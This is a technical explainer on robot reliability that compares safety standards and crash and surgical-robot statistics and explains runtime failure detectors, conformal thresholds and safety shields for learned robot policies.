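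The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed at most once a year, the level limits the probability of failure per demand. For a function needed more often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849-1, a machinery standard last revised in 2023, has five performance levels (PLs), from a to e, which all limit dangerous failures per hour. The levels correspond roughly as follows.

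| IEC 61508 | ISO 13849-1 | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand, for rare demands (IEC 61508 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – |
| SIL 1 | PL b and c | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | – | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% to 0.01% |

A safety function can fail in nearly 10% of demands and still meet SIL 1 if demands are rare. If a demand arises only once in ten years, a 10% failure rate leaves people unprotected about once a century. A protective stop that people trigger 20 times a day has to meet a limit on failures per hour instead.

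Engineers choose a performance level (PL) under ISO 13849-1 by considering how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. If the injury could be serious and people are often exposed, the safety function needs PL d when they can avoid the hazard and PL e when they can hardly avoid it. Engineers then calculate the function's failure rate from component data, the amount of redundancy, the share of faults that automatic checks detect and the protection against failures with a common cause.

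At the highest failure rate PL d allows, a robot's stop function fails dangerously once in a million hours on average, or once in 114 years of continuous operation. A thousand robots running day and night could have about nine such failures a year. Most would probably injure no one, because someone has to need the stop while it isn't working.

These hourly rates cover random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. For design errors in software, the standards require particular methods of specification, programming, review and testing. A policy that misjudges every glass mug is more like a design error than a random hardware failure, so component data can't give a failure rate for it.

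### Individual risk of death

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counts deaths instead of equipment failures. Its approach came from nuclear power. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. He thought public opinion should be the basis for evaluating risk. HSE noted that this use of "tolerable" was new.

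According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its 1992 document on nuclear power defined three regions of risk. HSE extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). They apply to one person's risk of death over one year:

- Above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, the risk is normally unacceptable.
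- Below about one in a million, it is broadly acceptable for both groups.
- Between these levels, it is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An employer must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose a worker shares a workspace with an industrial arm that makes a dangerous movement once every ten years. The worker is within reach 5% of the time, and 1% of the resulting collisions are fatal. The worker's annual risk of death is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 20,000. This is one-twentieth of the limit for workers, but it is not broadly acceptable, so the employer still has to look for ways to reduce it.

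Guards that halve the risk would prevent 100 × 10 × 0.000025 = 0.025 deaths over ten years. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, which makes the benefit about £25,000 before counting non-fatal injuries. The employer should fit the guards unless they cost much more than that. An employer who leaves out a cheap guard can therefore break the rules even if the machine is well within the numerical limit.

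HSE says it wrote the document to explain its own decisions, not to guide individual employers. Industry still widely uses it to set the boundaries between the three regions, according to the safety consultants Burnup and Smith.

### Medical devices and surgical robots

An operation can injure a patient even when every device works, and not operating can be worse. Medical regulators therefore weigh risks against benefits instead of setting one maximum probability of injury. ISO 14971:2019, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but lets them define which risks are acceptable. When a manufacturer can't practicably reduce a risk enough to meet those criteria, the device may still be acceptable if its medical benefits outweigh the risk. Manufacturers support this judgement with hazard analysis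 and clinical evidence, and they must keep monitoring the device after it goes on sale.

The US Food and Drug Administration collects such reports on surgical robots. Surgeons usually control these robots directly, so the malfunctions are mostly failures of hardware and conventional software. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in 14.7% of the reports, and instruments moved unintentionally in 8.6%. In 7.3%, surgeons switched from the robot to another method during the operation.

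Reports of deaths and injuries together averaged 83 per 100,000 procedures, or about one in 1,200. The true rate of harm caused by robots could be higher or lower, because hospitals and manufacturers don't report every event, and a report doesn't establish that the device caused the injury. Reports of deaths, injuries and changes of surgical method were about twice as common per procedure in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology. Those operations are more dangerous with or without a robot, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the robots worked less well.

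A survey of hospitals gives a better estimate of how often surgical robots themselves fail. *Robotic Equipment Malfunction During Robotic Prostatectomy* (Lavery et al., 2008) counted 34 critical failures in 8,240 prostate operations, or 0.4%. Surgical teams cancelled 24 of these operations before they started and switched to conventional surgery in the other ten. The 0.4% is easier to accept because surgeons could usually postpone the operation or complete it another way. To decide whether the robot is worth using at all, surgeons would also need to know how often patients are harmed when the same operation is done without one.

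### Driving

In the United States, people usually judge self-driving cars by comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites government figures of 39,254 US traffic deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. No federal rule sets how far below this rate a driverless car must be. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles do suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation.

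Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
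| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row implies three Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With only three events, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, even if the human estimate is exactly right.

That estimate comes from police records for ordinary passenger vehicles and excludes freeway driving. Waymo adjusts it to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adds injury crashes that people didn't report to the police, which it assumes are 32% of the total. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction seems reasonable, because self-driving companies must report even minor crashes, but the true share of unreported crashes may differ between cities.

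The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The underlying study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), used crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They considered this likely or possible for 22% of the crashes. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% below that of human drivers.

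The reductions varied a lot by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures can both be right because they cover different years and kinds of crash, and the IIHS researchers did not adjust for where in the city the cars drove. A claim like "safer than human drivers" therefore depends on which crashes and which human miles go into the comparison.

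Other drivers also limit how low a self-driving car's crash rate can go. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

Fatality rates are harder to compare because deaths are so rare. At the national rate, 271 million miles would involve about three deaths, too few for a firm comparison. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles before anyone knows how its fatality rate compares. Human drivers would cause about 12 deaths over that distance. He also points out that most of Waymo's miles come from places with fairly good driving conditions. Crash rates depend on the distribution of conditions, so a rate measured in Phoenix may not hold in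 a snowstorm.

Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* reports Bloomberg's criticism that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research Waymo cites. Waymo replied that the papers were peer reviewed and that researchers can get the raw data. The IIHS study analyzed the data independently but used Waymo's mileage figures. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

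Critics' comparisons can also be unreliable. In *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* (2026), the advocacy group Open Plans publicised a report that put Waymo's rate of deadly or serious crashes at one and a half times that of New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. The researchers later retracted the safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's crash data, according to an editor's note on Nessen's article *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* (2026).

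Even with good data, someone would have to decide which human drivers to use as the standard. The average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones, so a car can beat the average without being safer than a sober, attentive driver.

### Rules for robots

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete installation, including its gripper, workpieces and surroundings. The standard sets performance levels for safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits. The 2011 edition generally required performance level d (PL d) and a structure in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition gives more explicit requirements for individual functions. Part 2 also now includes the limits on contact force and pressure that used to be in a separate technical specification,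 which Mensah and Kress-Gazit used for their simulated stove.

ISO 10218 doesn't limit how often a robot fails its task. An arm that misses every mug could comply if it stops when it should and never presses too hard on a person. If a dropped object could hurt someone, the installer must reduce that risk, for example with a gripper that holds on during a power cut or a barrier that keeps people away. The standard doesn't cover robots in private homes.

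Robots that must balance actively need different rules. An emergency stop can cut power to an ordinary arm's motors and leave the arm at rest, but a humanoid that loses motor power may fall on someone. ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that balance actively on legs or wheels, is still a draft, so makers have no dedicated international standard for these robots yet. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

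The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess and reduce a machine's risks, including risks from behaviour that changes as the machine learns. A learning machine's control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. An outside body must assess a system with "self-evolving behaviour" if it uses machine learning to perform a safety function.

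That last rule probably affects few of today's robot policies. If a learned policy only moves mugs and a conventional scanner triggers the protective stop, machine learning doesn't perform the safety function. The rule could apply if the policy itself has to detect a hand and stop. People may also dispute whether a policy counts as self-evolving if its maker trained it once and then fixed its weights. Whether or not the rule applies, the regulation sets no maximum failure rate.

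Neither ISO 10218 nor the EU regulation limits how often a learned policy can fail at its task, and the draft standard for balancing robots also covers safety rather than task success. A buyer who wants a robot to put 99% of mugs on the shelf has to write that figure into a contract.

### The thresholds side by side

| Field and document | Event | Exposure | Limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
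| Aircraft systems, FAA | Catastrophic failure condition | Flight hour | About 10⁻⁹ for each condition | Redundancy, fault analysis, controlled development |
| Electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, SIL 2 | Dangerous failure of a safety function | Hour, or demand if demands are rare | Below 10⁻⁶ per hour or 1% per demand | Component data, redundancy, controlled development |
| Machinery, ISO 13849-1, PL d | Dangerous failure of a safety function | Hour | Below 10⁻⁶ | Component data, redundancy, automatic checks |
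| Work and public safety, HSE | Death of an individual | Year | 1 in 1,000 for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public | Risk assessment, proof that the risk is ALARP |
| Medical devices, ISO 14971 | Harm, by severity | Manufacturer chooses | No fixed number | Hazard analysis, clinical evidence, monitoring |
| Driving, US practice | Crash, by severity | Mile | No fixed number; comparison with human drivers | Crash reports and mileage |
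| Industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025 | Dangerous failure of a safety function; harmful contact | Hour; each contact | Performance level for each function; force and pressure limits | Calculation, inspection, measurement |
| Balancing robots, ISO 25785-1 | Safety hazards, including falls | Draft | None in force | Draft |
| Machinery sold in the EU, Regulation 2023/1230 | Harm from the machine | None specified | No fixed number | Risk assessment, outside assessment in some cases |

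The numerical limits all concern harm or the loss of a protection against it, but they aren't equivalent even in the same unit. For someone who works 1,800 hours a year, HSE's annual limit of one in 1,000 is about one death in 1.8 million working hours. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the US traffic death rate is about one in 3.4 million hours of driving. Both are numerically close to the PL d limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. But HSE's figure is one worker's total risk of being killed at work, the traffic figure includes everyone who dies in a crash, and the PL d figure is for failures of a protection such as a protective stop, which can fail for hours without anyone getting hurt.

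## Detecting failures and preventing harm during operation

Safeguards can make a robot do harm less often even if it fails its task as often as before. The rate of harmful failures is a product of three numbers:

harmful failures per attempt = *p* × *m* × *h*

Here *p* is the failure rate, *m* is the share of failures that no person or device catches in time, and *h* is the share of those uncaught failures that do harm.

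Suppose the mug-shelving arm makes 60 attempts an hour and fails 10% of them. A detector catches 90% of the failures in time, and 1% of the failures it misses injure someone or damage property. Harmful failures then occur in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 of attempts, or one in 10,000. That is about once every 167 hours of work, compared with about once every 17 hours without the detector.

The detector can also raise false alarms on successful attempts. If it does so in 5% of them, it calls a person about 8 times an hour, 5.4 times for real failures and 2.7 times for false alarms. If each call takes two minutes, one person can look after at most three such robots. Reducing the arm's failure rate to 1% would cut the calls to about 3.5 an hour, but about 85% of them would be false alarms, and the person might start to ignore the calls.

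The three numbers can also depend on each other. A detector will probably catch slow failures, like a mug gradually tipping over, more often than sudden ones, like a kettle slipping out of the gripper. If it catches 90% of all failures but only half of the harmful ones, *h* rises from 1% to 5%, and the arm does harm about once every 33 hours. The formula also leaves out harm during successful attempts, which a failure detector isn't designed to detect.

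### Learning what success looks like

Many failure detectors train only on successful trials, because failures can damage the robot and happen in too many ways for anyone to collect them all. One of these detectors, FAIL-Detect, learns what is normal for a policy's inputs and outputs in successful trials and raises an alarm when a new trial differs too much. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) points out that such a detector can react to a harmless change in the scene and miss a small error that ruins the task.

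FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, developed, tries to avoid the harmless alarms by combining two signals:

1. **Unfamiliar observations.** One neural network has fixed, random weights. A second network learns to reproduce its output on camera images from successful trials, after the policy has encoded them. The two outputs are similar for familiar images and usually differ more for unfamiliar ones, so the difference serves as a score.
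2. **Uncertain actions.** The policy generates its movements partly at random, so FIPER samples many possible movements from the same images and measures how scattered they are.
3. **The alarm.** FIPER adds up each score over the last few steps and raises an alarm only if both totals are above their thresholds.

The second score uses entropy instead of variance. FIPER divides the space of movements into cells and computes −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of sampled movements in cell *i*. Suppose half the samples pass a bottle on the left and half pass it on the right, each group in a single cell. The variance is large, but the entropy is only 1 bit because the policy has two clear options. If the samples were spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy would be 4 bits, which suggests the policy has no clear plan.

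### Setting the threshold

Both FAIL-Detect and FIPER set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses scores from past trials to limit the rate of false alarms. In the simplest version, a developer runs the robot until it has succeeded in, say, 50 trials and records the highest score from each of them. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 10%, the developer sets the threshold at the 46th smallest of these 50 scores. If the next successful trial comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Only the five highest places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%.

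This calculation works for any score, however bad, so it doesn't measure how many failures the detector will catch. A score unrelated to failure would still meet the 10% limit on false alarms but would catch only about 10% of failures.

The 9.8% is also an average over all the sets of 50 trials that the developer might have collected. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, warn that a detector calibrated on one set can do worse than the stated limit. In this example, about 43% of sets would give a false alarm rate above 10%, and one in 20 would give a rate above 17%. Small sets also limit how low a rate the method can guarantee. With ten successful trials, the lowest is 1/11, or about 9%, even with the threshold at the highest score.

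### How many failures detectors catch

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two physical ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). They calibrated it on 50 successful trials for each simulated task and ten for each physical one. About 70% of the 1,540 test trials took place in changed conditions, such as with blocks of a different size.

The table gives the average results for different alarm rules. The last two columns apply these results to the arm that makes 60 attempts an hour and fails 10% of them, again assuming 1% of uncaught failures do harm.

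| Alarm rule | Failures detected | False alarms in successful trials | Calls per hour | Hours per harmful failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 92% | 35% | 24 | 208 |
| Both signals, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 13 | 60 |
| Both signals, constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 11 | 41 |
| Either signal, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 36 | 238 |

The first row shows FIPER's main version, which catches most failures but also interrupts about a third of the successful trials. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this version's threshold. Römer and colleagues chose the threshold and the number of steps to add up that gave the best results on the same five tasks, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The hours in the last column are also a best case, because they are calculated as if every alarm before the end of a trial came early enough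 to prevent harm.

Detection methods can be compared by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a method classifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%. In a test by FIPER's developers, FIPER averaged 78% and FAIL-Detect's own score averaged 69%. FIPER's balanced accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for the chair task, which had only 20 test trials.

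*RAFAIL* handles harmless changes differently, by monitoring relationships between pairs of things, such as the gripper and the mug or the mug and the shelf. It gives each pair more weight at the stages of the task where that pair matters. A vision-language model labels those stages before deployment, so it doesn't have to run during the task. The method reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on three physical tasks, against 65.2% for the best alternative that Schneider and colleagues tested. FIPER was tested on different tasks, so we can't tell which method is better. At 73.4%, a detector with equal error rates on failures and successes would miss about 27% of failures and interrupt about 27% of successes.

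*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) monitors whether a policy's successive plans are inconsistent and whether the task has stopped progressing. Römer and colleagues tested the check for inconsistent plans and found that summing its score over the whole trial could raise accuracy but delayed the alarm. Failed trials tend to last longer, so their totals grow larger whatever the robot is doing. An accurate detector can therefore raise the alarm too late for anyone to act.

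Time matters even more for a drone. The one in Farid and colleagues' experiments takes about half a second to stop and receives 20 images a second, so its failure predictor has to predict a crash at least ten images ahead. They trained the predictor on simulated flights, where they could generate as many crashes as they needed. In 30 real flights, it predicted all 11 crashes and raised three false alarms in the other 19. The researchers checked each alarm by repeating the flight without the predictor. With only 11 crashes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 24%. A similar predictor for an arm that grasps mugs missed one of seven failures and raised three false alarms in 23 successes.

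Failure predictors are harder to train when failures are rare. If an arm fails 10% of the time, a predictor that never raises an alarm is right 90% of the time. Farid and colleagues therefore let the developer weight missed failures and false alarms separately.

### When conditions change after calibration

Conformal prediction assumes that new trials come from the same distribution as the calibration trials. Suppose the highest scores in successful trials are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the threshold is 1.9. The café then installs a new counter, which adds 0.5 to every score without affecting how well the arm works. The false alarm rate rises from 10% to 60%. The detector could also miss more failures if the shift introduces a new kind of failure that produces low scores.

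FIPER's results are consistent with this problem. Römer and colleagues set false alarm limits between 1% and 10%, but the two versions that used conformal thresholds and both signals had average false alarm rates of 13% and 16%. The changed conditions probably explain some of the excess. Using the same successful trials for both training and calibration, which the guarantee doesn't strictly allow, may also have contributed.

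A threshold that adjusts during operation can partly solve this. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use a margin *q* around a robot's predictions and update it after each one:

new *q* = old *q* + η(error − α)

The error is 1 if the true value was outside the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 10% and η = 0.1, the margin grows by 0.09 after an error and shrinks by 0.01 after a correct prediction. This keeps the long-run error rate near 10% even if conditions change, but the guarantee is loose over short periods. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee allows errors in up to 21% of any 100 predictions and 11.1% of any 1,000. The errors could all come just after someone turns off the lights, when the robot most needs a warning. The method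 also requires the robot to find out soon afterwards whether each prediction was right.

### Inferring a shift from failures

A robot's results can reveal a shift that doesn't show up in its camera images. Farid and colleagues base a test on this idea, counting a change as OOD only if it makes a policy perform worse. They first train a policy with a guaranteed limit on how badly it performs on average under the training conditions. For their grasping arm, they guarantee with 99% confidence a failure rate of at most 10% on mugs.

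The robot then makes *n* attempts in a new place and fails in a share *f* of them. If the true failure rate there were still at most 10%, the probability of a result at least this bad would be no more than

exp(−2*n*(*f* − 0.1)²), for *f* above 0.1

If this is below 5%, the test indicates a shift. A failure rate of 60% takes about six attempts to detect. A failure rate of 20% takes about 150 attempts, about 30 of them failures. An arm that makes 60 attempts an hour would take two and a half hours to make that many.

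On the real arm, the test reported a shift after three attempts to grasp bowls. With a small drone, it detected wind of about 5 metres a second from a fan, even though wind doesn't appear in the depth images that the policy receives. It missed a smaller change, in which the obstacles were closer together. After ten flights, the evidence for a shift had reached 81%, below the 95% required to report one.

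The test also rarely flags harmless changes. In one simulation, the obstacles were arranged differently but were no harder to avoid. The test reported a shift in 0.1% of cases, compared with at least 98% for two common detectors based on the policy's output.

This method detects a shift only after the robot has performed badly, which is a serious problem if its failures can hurt someone. The calculation also assumes a number of attempts fixed in advance, so an owner who checks after every attempt needs a sequential test.

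### Safety shields

A safety shield checks each movement before the robot makes it and replaces any movement that would break a fixed rule, such as "don't drive forward if an obstacle is close". It doesn't require an estimate of whether the task is going well. It mainly reduces *h* in the harm formula, but it can also prevent harm in successful attempts.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a shield for mobile robots. A large model turns the instruction, and in some versions an image, into a short list of numbers. A much smaller network combines these numbers with readings from a distance sensor and chooses the movement. Current tools can't verify the large model because it is too complex, but the small network has only two layers of 32 units. A program can therefore search for sets of sensor readings for which the network makes a safe choice,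 whatever numbers the large model supplies. When the robot's readings fall within one of these sets, it acts without a further check. Otherwise, the shield checks the network's choice.

The system was tested on a wheeled robot in a real room, with 18 trials. With the shield off, the robot reached its goal in 61.1% of trials and collided in 27.8% (five of 18). With the shield on, it reached its goal equally often and had no collisions. If each condition had 18 trials, chance alone would produce a difference in collisions this large less than 5% of the time. Zero collisions in 18 trials is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence.

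The shield therefore reduced harm but not task failures, which stayed at 38.9%, because a robot that avoids a wall may still not reach its goal. In simulation, shielding eliminated all safety-rule violations but sometimes lowered the robot's success rate. A version built on a VLA had broken a rule in only 2.7% of trials without the shield, but its success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2% with the shield on.

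A shield protects only against hazards that its sensors measure correctly and its rules describe. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass placed too near the edge of a table, which a distance reading can't identify as dangerous. The verification is also statistical. On the real robot, it gave 97.6% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the approved readings were unsafe.

### When stopping is dangerous

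Most of these safeguards depend on the robot being able to stop safely, but a balancing humanoid may fall if its motors lose power. An arm that freezes while pouring boiling water will keep pouring, and a sudden stop can spill water from a full pan.

If a share *s* of stops does harm, the detector adds its own term to the formula:

harmful events per attempt = *p* × *m* × *h* + [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*a*] × *s*

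where *a* is the false alarm rate in good attempts. The square bracket is the number of stops per attempt, which is 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135 for the mug-shelving arm. If one stop in 1,000 does harm, stops cause more harm than the failures that the detector misses, and the time between harmful events falls from 167 hours to about 71. If more than about one stop in 150 does harm, the arm would be safer without the detector.

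Some robots need a safer response than stopping. An arm pouring from a kettle could tilt the kettle back and set it down, and a humanoid could lower itself to the floor while its motors still work. These responses take time, so the alarm has to come earlier, which tends to produce more false alarms. Leaving the response to the policy that was already controlling the robot is unwise, because the alarm may mean that the policy is in a state its training didn't cover. A separate controller is a better choice, but it needs testing from the awkward positions in which it will take over.

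Huang and colleagues tested a fallback of this kind in a driving simulator where the car couldn't go slower than 20 metres a second. Their system switched from a fast policy to a cautious one when it predicted, after allowing for the margin of error, that another car would be too close. Each trial ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision. When they raised the top speed from the 30 metres a second used in training to 50, the fast policy alone lasted 13.3 seconds on average and the switching system lasted 34.9. The switching system still crashed in some trials, and it averaged 25 metres a second, compared with 36 for the fast policy.

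## The argument against accepting a 5-15% failure rate

The argument that people shouldn't accept a robot that fails 5% to 15% of its attempts has five premises:

1. Robots make so many attempts that even a 5% failure rate means frequent failures.
2. Most jobs have several steps, and the failure rates of the steps compound.
3. Physical failures can be irreversible, and they can hurt people who never chose to use the robot.
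4. Failures in unfamiliar conditions are hard to foresee, and they can happen to every robot that runs the same model.
5. People or existing machines already do the work better.

Each premise holds for some jobs and not for others.

### Failures per shift

A robot arm that makes one attempt a minute makes 480 in an eight-hour shift. A 5% failure rate means 24 failures per shift, or one every 20 minutes, and a 15% rate means 72, or one about every seven minutes. To average one failure per shift, the arm would need a failure rate of about 0.2%. The Hindustan Times similarly says that, for commercial robots, doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years.

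Whether 72 failures a shift are too many depends on the consequences of each one. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025) describes an Amazon robot that packs items into fabric shelves. Engineers designed its movements, and only parts of the system, such as its vision, are learned, so it isn't a VLA. It failed in 14.1% of 100,000 attempts, near the top of the 5-15% range. The failure rate was 9% when it inserted an item into free space and 33% when it first had to push other items aside.

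The robot still stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At these rates, it would fail about 37 times an hour. Amazon even lets it make some attempts that are more likely than usual to fail. If the elastic bands across a shelf haven't opened fully, the robot tries anyway, because fetching the item has already taken most of the time and 60% of these attempts succeed. Hudson and colleagues want to change this as the system grows, since the bands account for 19% of the items that fall on the floor.

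### Failures over several steps

If a robot fails 5% of the time at each of ten independent steps, it completes the whole job about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If it fails 15% of the time at each step, it completes the job only about 20% of the time. For the whole job to fail 5-15% of the time, each step could fail only about 0.5-1.6% of the time.

More training data of the usual kind may not be enough to reach such low rates. *RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) reports that the best specialised policies put a T-shirt on a hanger only about 75% of the time, even after training on more than 5,000 demonstrations. The paper attributes this to the demonstrations, which are mostly clean successes. In DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, only 3.68% of episodes include a recovery from a mistake. Policies therefore have few examples of how to recover when a failed stage blocks the next one.

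The 60% and 20% figures also assume that the robot gets only one try at each step. Two independent tries per step would raise the completion rates for the ten-step job to 98% and 80%. Hu and colleagues teach robots to retry. When a failure looks imminent during training, a person takes over, moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the step. The robot learns from both movements. Moving back is usually easier to learn than completing the step. When the task is to hang up a shirt, for example, the shirt can lie on the table in many positions that allow a new attempt, but only a few positions count as being on the hanger. On three physical tasks and one simulated task, this method beat the previous best with a tenth of the data.

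Retries help much less if the same thing goes wrong every time. Suppose a step fails 15% of the time, and in a third of those cases the robot would fail however often it tried. Even unlimited retries then raise the step's success rate only to 95%, and the ten-step job still fails 40% of the time. *FAR* (2026) presents a way to avoid repeating a failure by adjusting the policy away from movements that have just failed and adding small random changes to the next try.

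Failures at different steps may also be linked, which can make the average success rate higher than the multiplication suggests. If 5% of kitchens are so dark that a robot fails at every step, and it never fails in the others, then each step has a 95% success rate. The ten-step job also has a 95% success rate, but the robot never works for the people with dark kitchens.

### Irreversible harm

Some failures can't be fixed by trying again. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that a robot makes the same movement whether it pours boiling water into a mug or onto a child's hand. Cooking errors are milder, but Epoch AI considers them unrecoverable too because so much depends on timing.

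A robot may hurt someone who did not choose to use it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. Agility keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from workers, Understanding AI reports. 1X, which plans to put humanoids in homes, is excluding families with young children from its testing programme.

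Most failures are much less serious, though. Amazon's observers classified every attempt by the stowing robot:

| Result of a failed attempt | Share of all attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The robot kept hold of the item | 9.31% | 65.8% |
| An item fell on the floor | 3.77% | 26.6% |
| Another problem, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% | 5.8% |
| The robot damaged an item | 0.24% | 1.7% |

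In about two-thirds of the failures, the robot only lost some time, typically 18 to 20 seconds, and could put the item back in the queue. Only one failure in 58 damaged anything. Even so, Hudson and colleagues say damage must be very rare for such a system to be commercially viable. Their counts cover goods, so they don't show how often a robot would injure someone.

To prevent injuries, almost all of a robot's failures would have to be harmless. An arm that makes 60 attempts an hour and fails 10% of them has six failures an hour. To stay below one harmful event in a million hours, fewer than about one in 6 million of its failures could do harm. Amazon's robot damages goods about 100,000 times as often per failure as this limit allows, although damage such as a creased book is less serious than an injury. Showing that a robot meets the limit would take about 18 million harmless failures in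 a row.

This calculation is only an illustration, because no standard sets such a limit for task failures. The limit of one failure in a million hours applies to machinery safety functions such as a protective stop, and a robot can drop a mug while its stop still works. If one task failure in 6,000 puts someone in danger, and the stop independently fails to protect them one time in 1,000, one task failure in 6 million harms someone.

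The task failure rate makes little difference to this result. At a 5% failure rate, no more than one failure in 3 million could be allowed to cause harm, and at 15%, one in 9 million. Even at 1%, the limit would be one in 600,000. The danger of irreversible harm is therefore a better argument for barriers, force limits and independent stops than for reducing the task failure rate from 10% to 1%. Barez also recommends protection that doesn't depend on the model being right, such as zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter.

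### Failures across a fleet

An owner can plan for a 10% failure rate more easily if the failures come from known causes, but in unfamiliar conditions the causes are often unknown. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* that humanoids' performance drops quickly on tasks they aren't well trained for. Understanding AI describes a robot from the Chinese company Galbot that needs new training for every product added to its pharmaceutical warehouse. The company says this takes only five minutes, but someone has to know that a product is new before they can train the robot on it.

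If many robots run the same policy, one unfamiliar object can cause failures everywhere at once. Suppose a café chain has 1,000 arms that each make 60 attempts an hour and fail 2% of them. If each failure takes two minutes of someone's time, 40 people can deal with all 1,200 failures an hour. The chain then introduces a glass mug for a fifth of its orders, and the arms drop half of these mugs. The failure rate rises to 11.6%, and the chain now needs 232 people.

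Different people sometimes make the same mistake too. *Comparative Study of Selected Order-Picking Methods* tested a system in which a light shows warehouse workers which bin to take an item from. Most of the errors happened because people thought the light referred to the bin above it, when it referred to the one below.

A shared policy also means that one update can fix a fault in every robot, or introduce a new one. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system in which robots detect their own failures and share human helpers. After two rounds of retraining, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an older method. However, *ARMADA* needed more help than the older method at first, so it had more room to improve.

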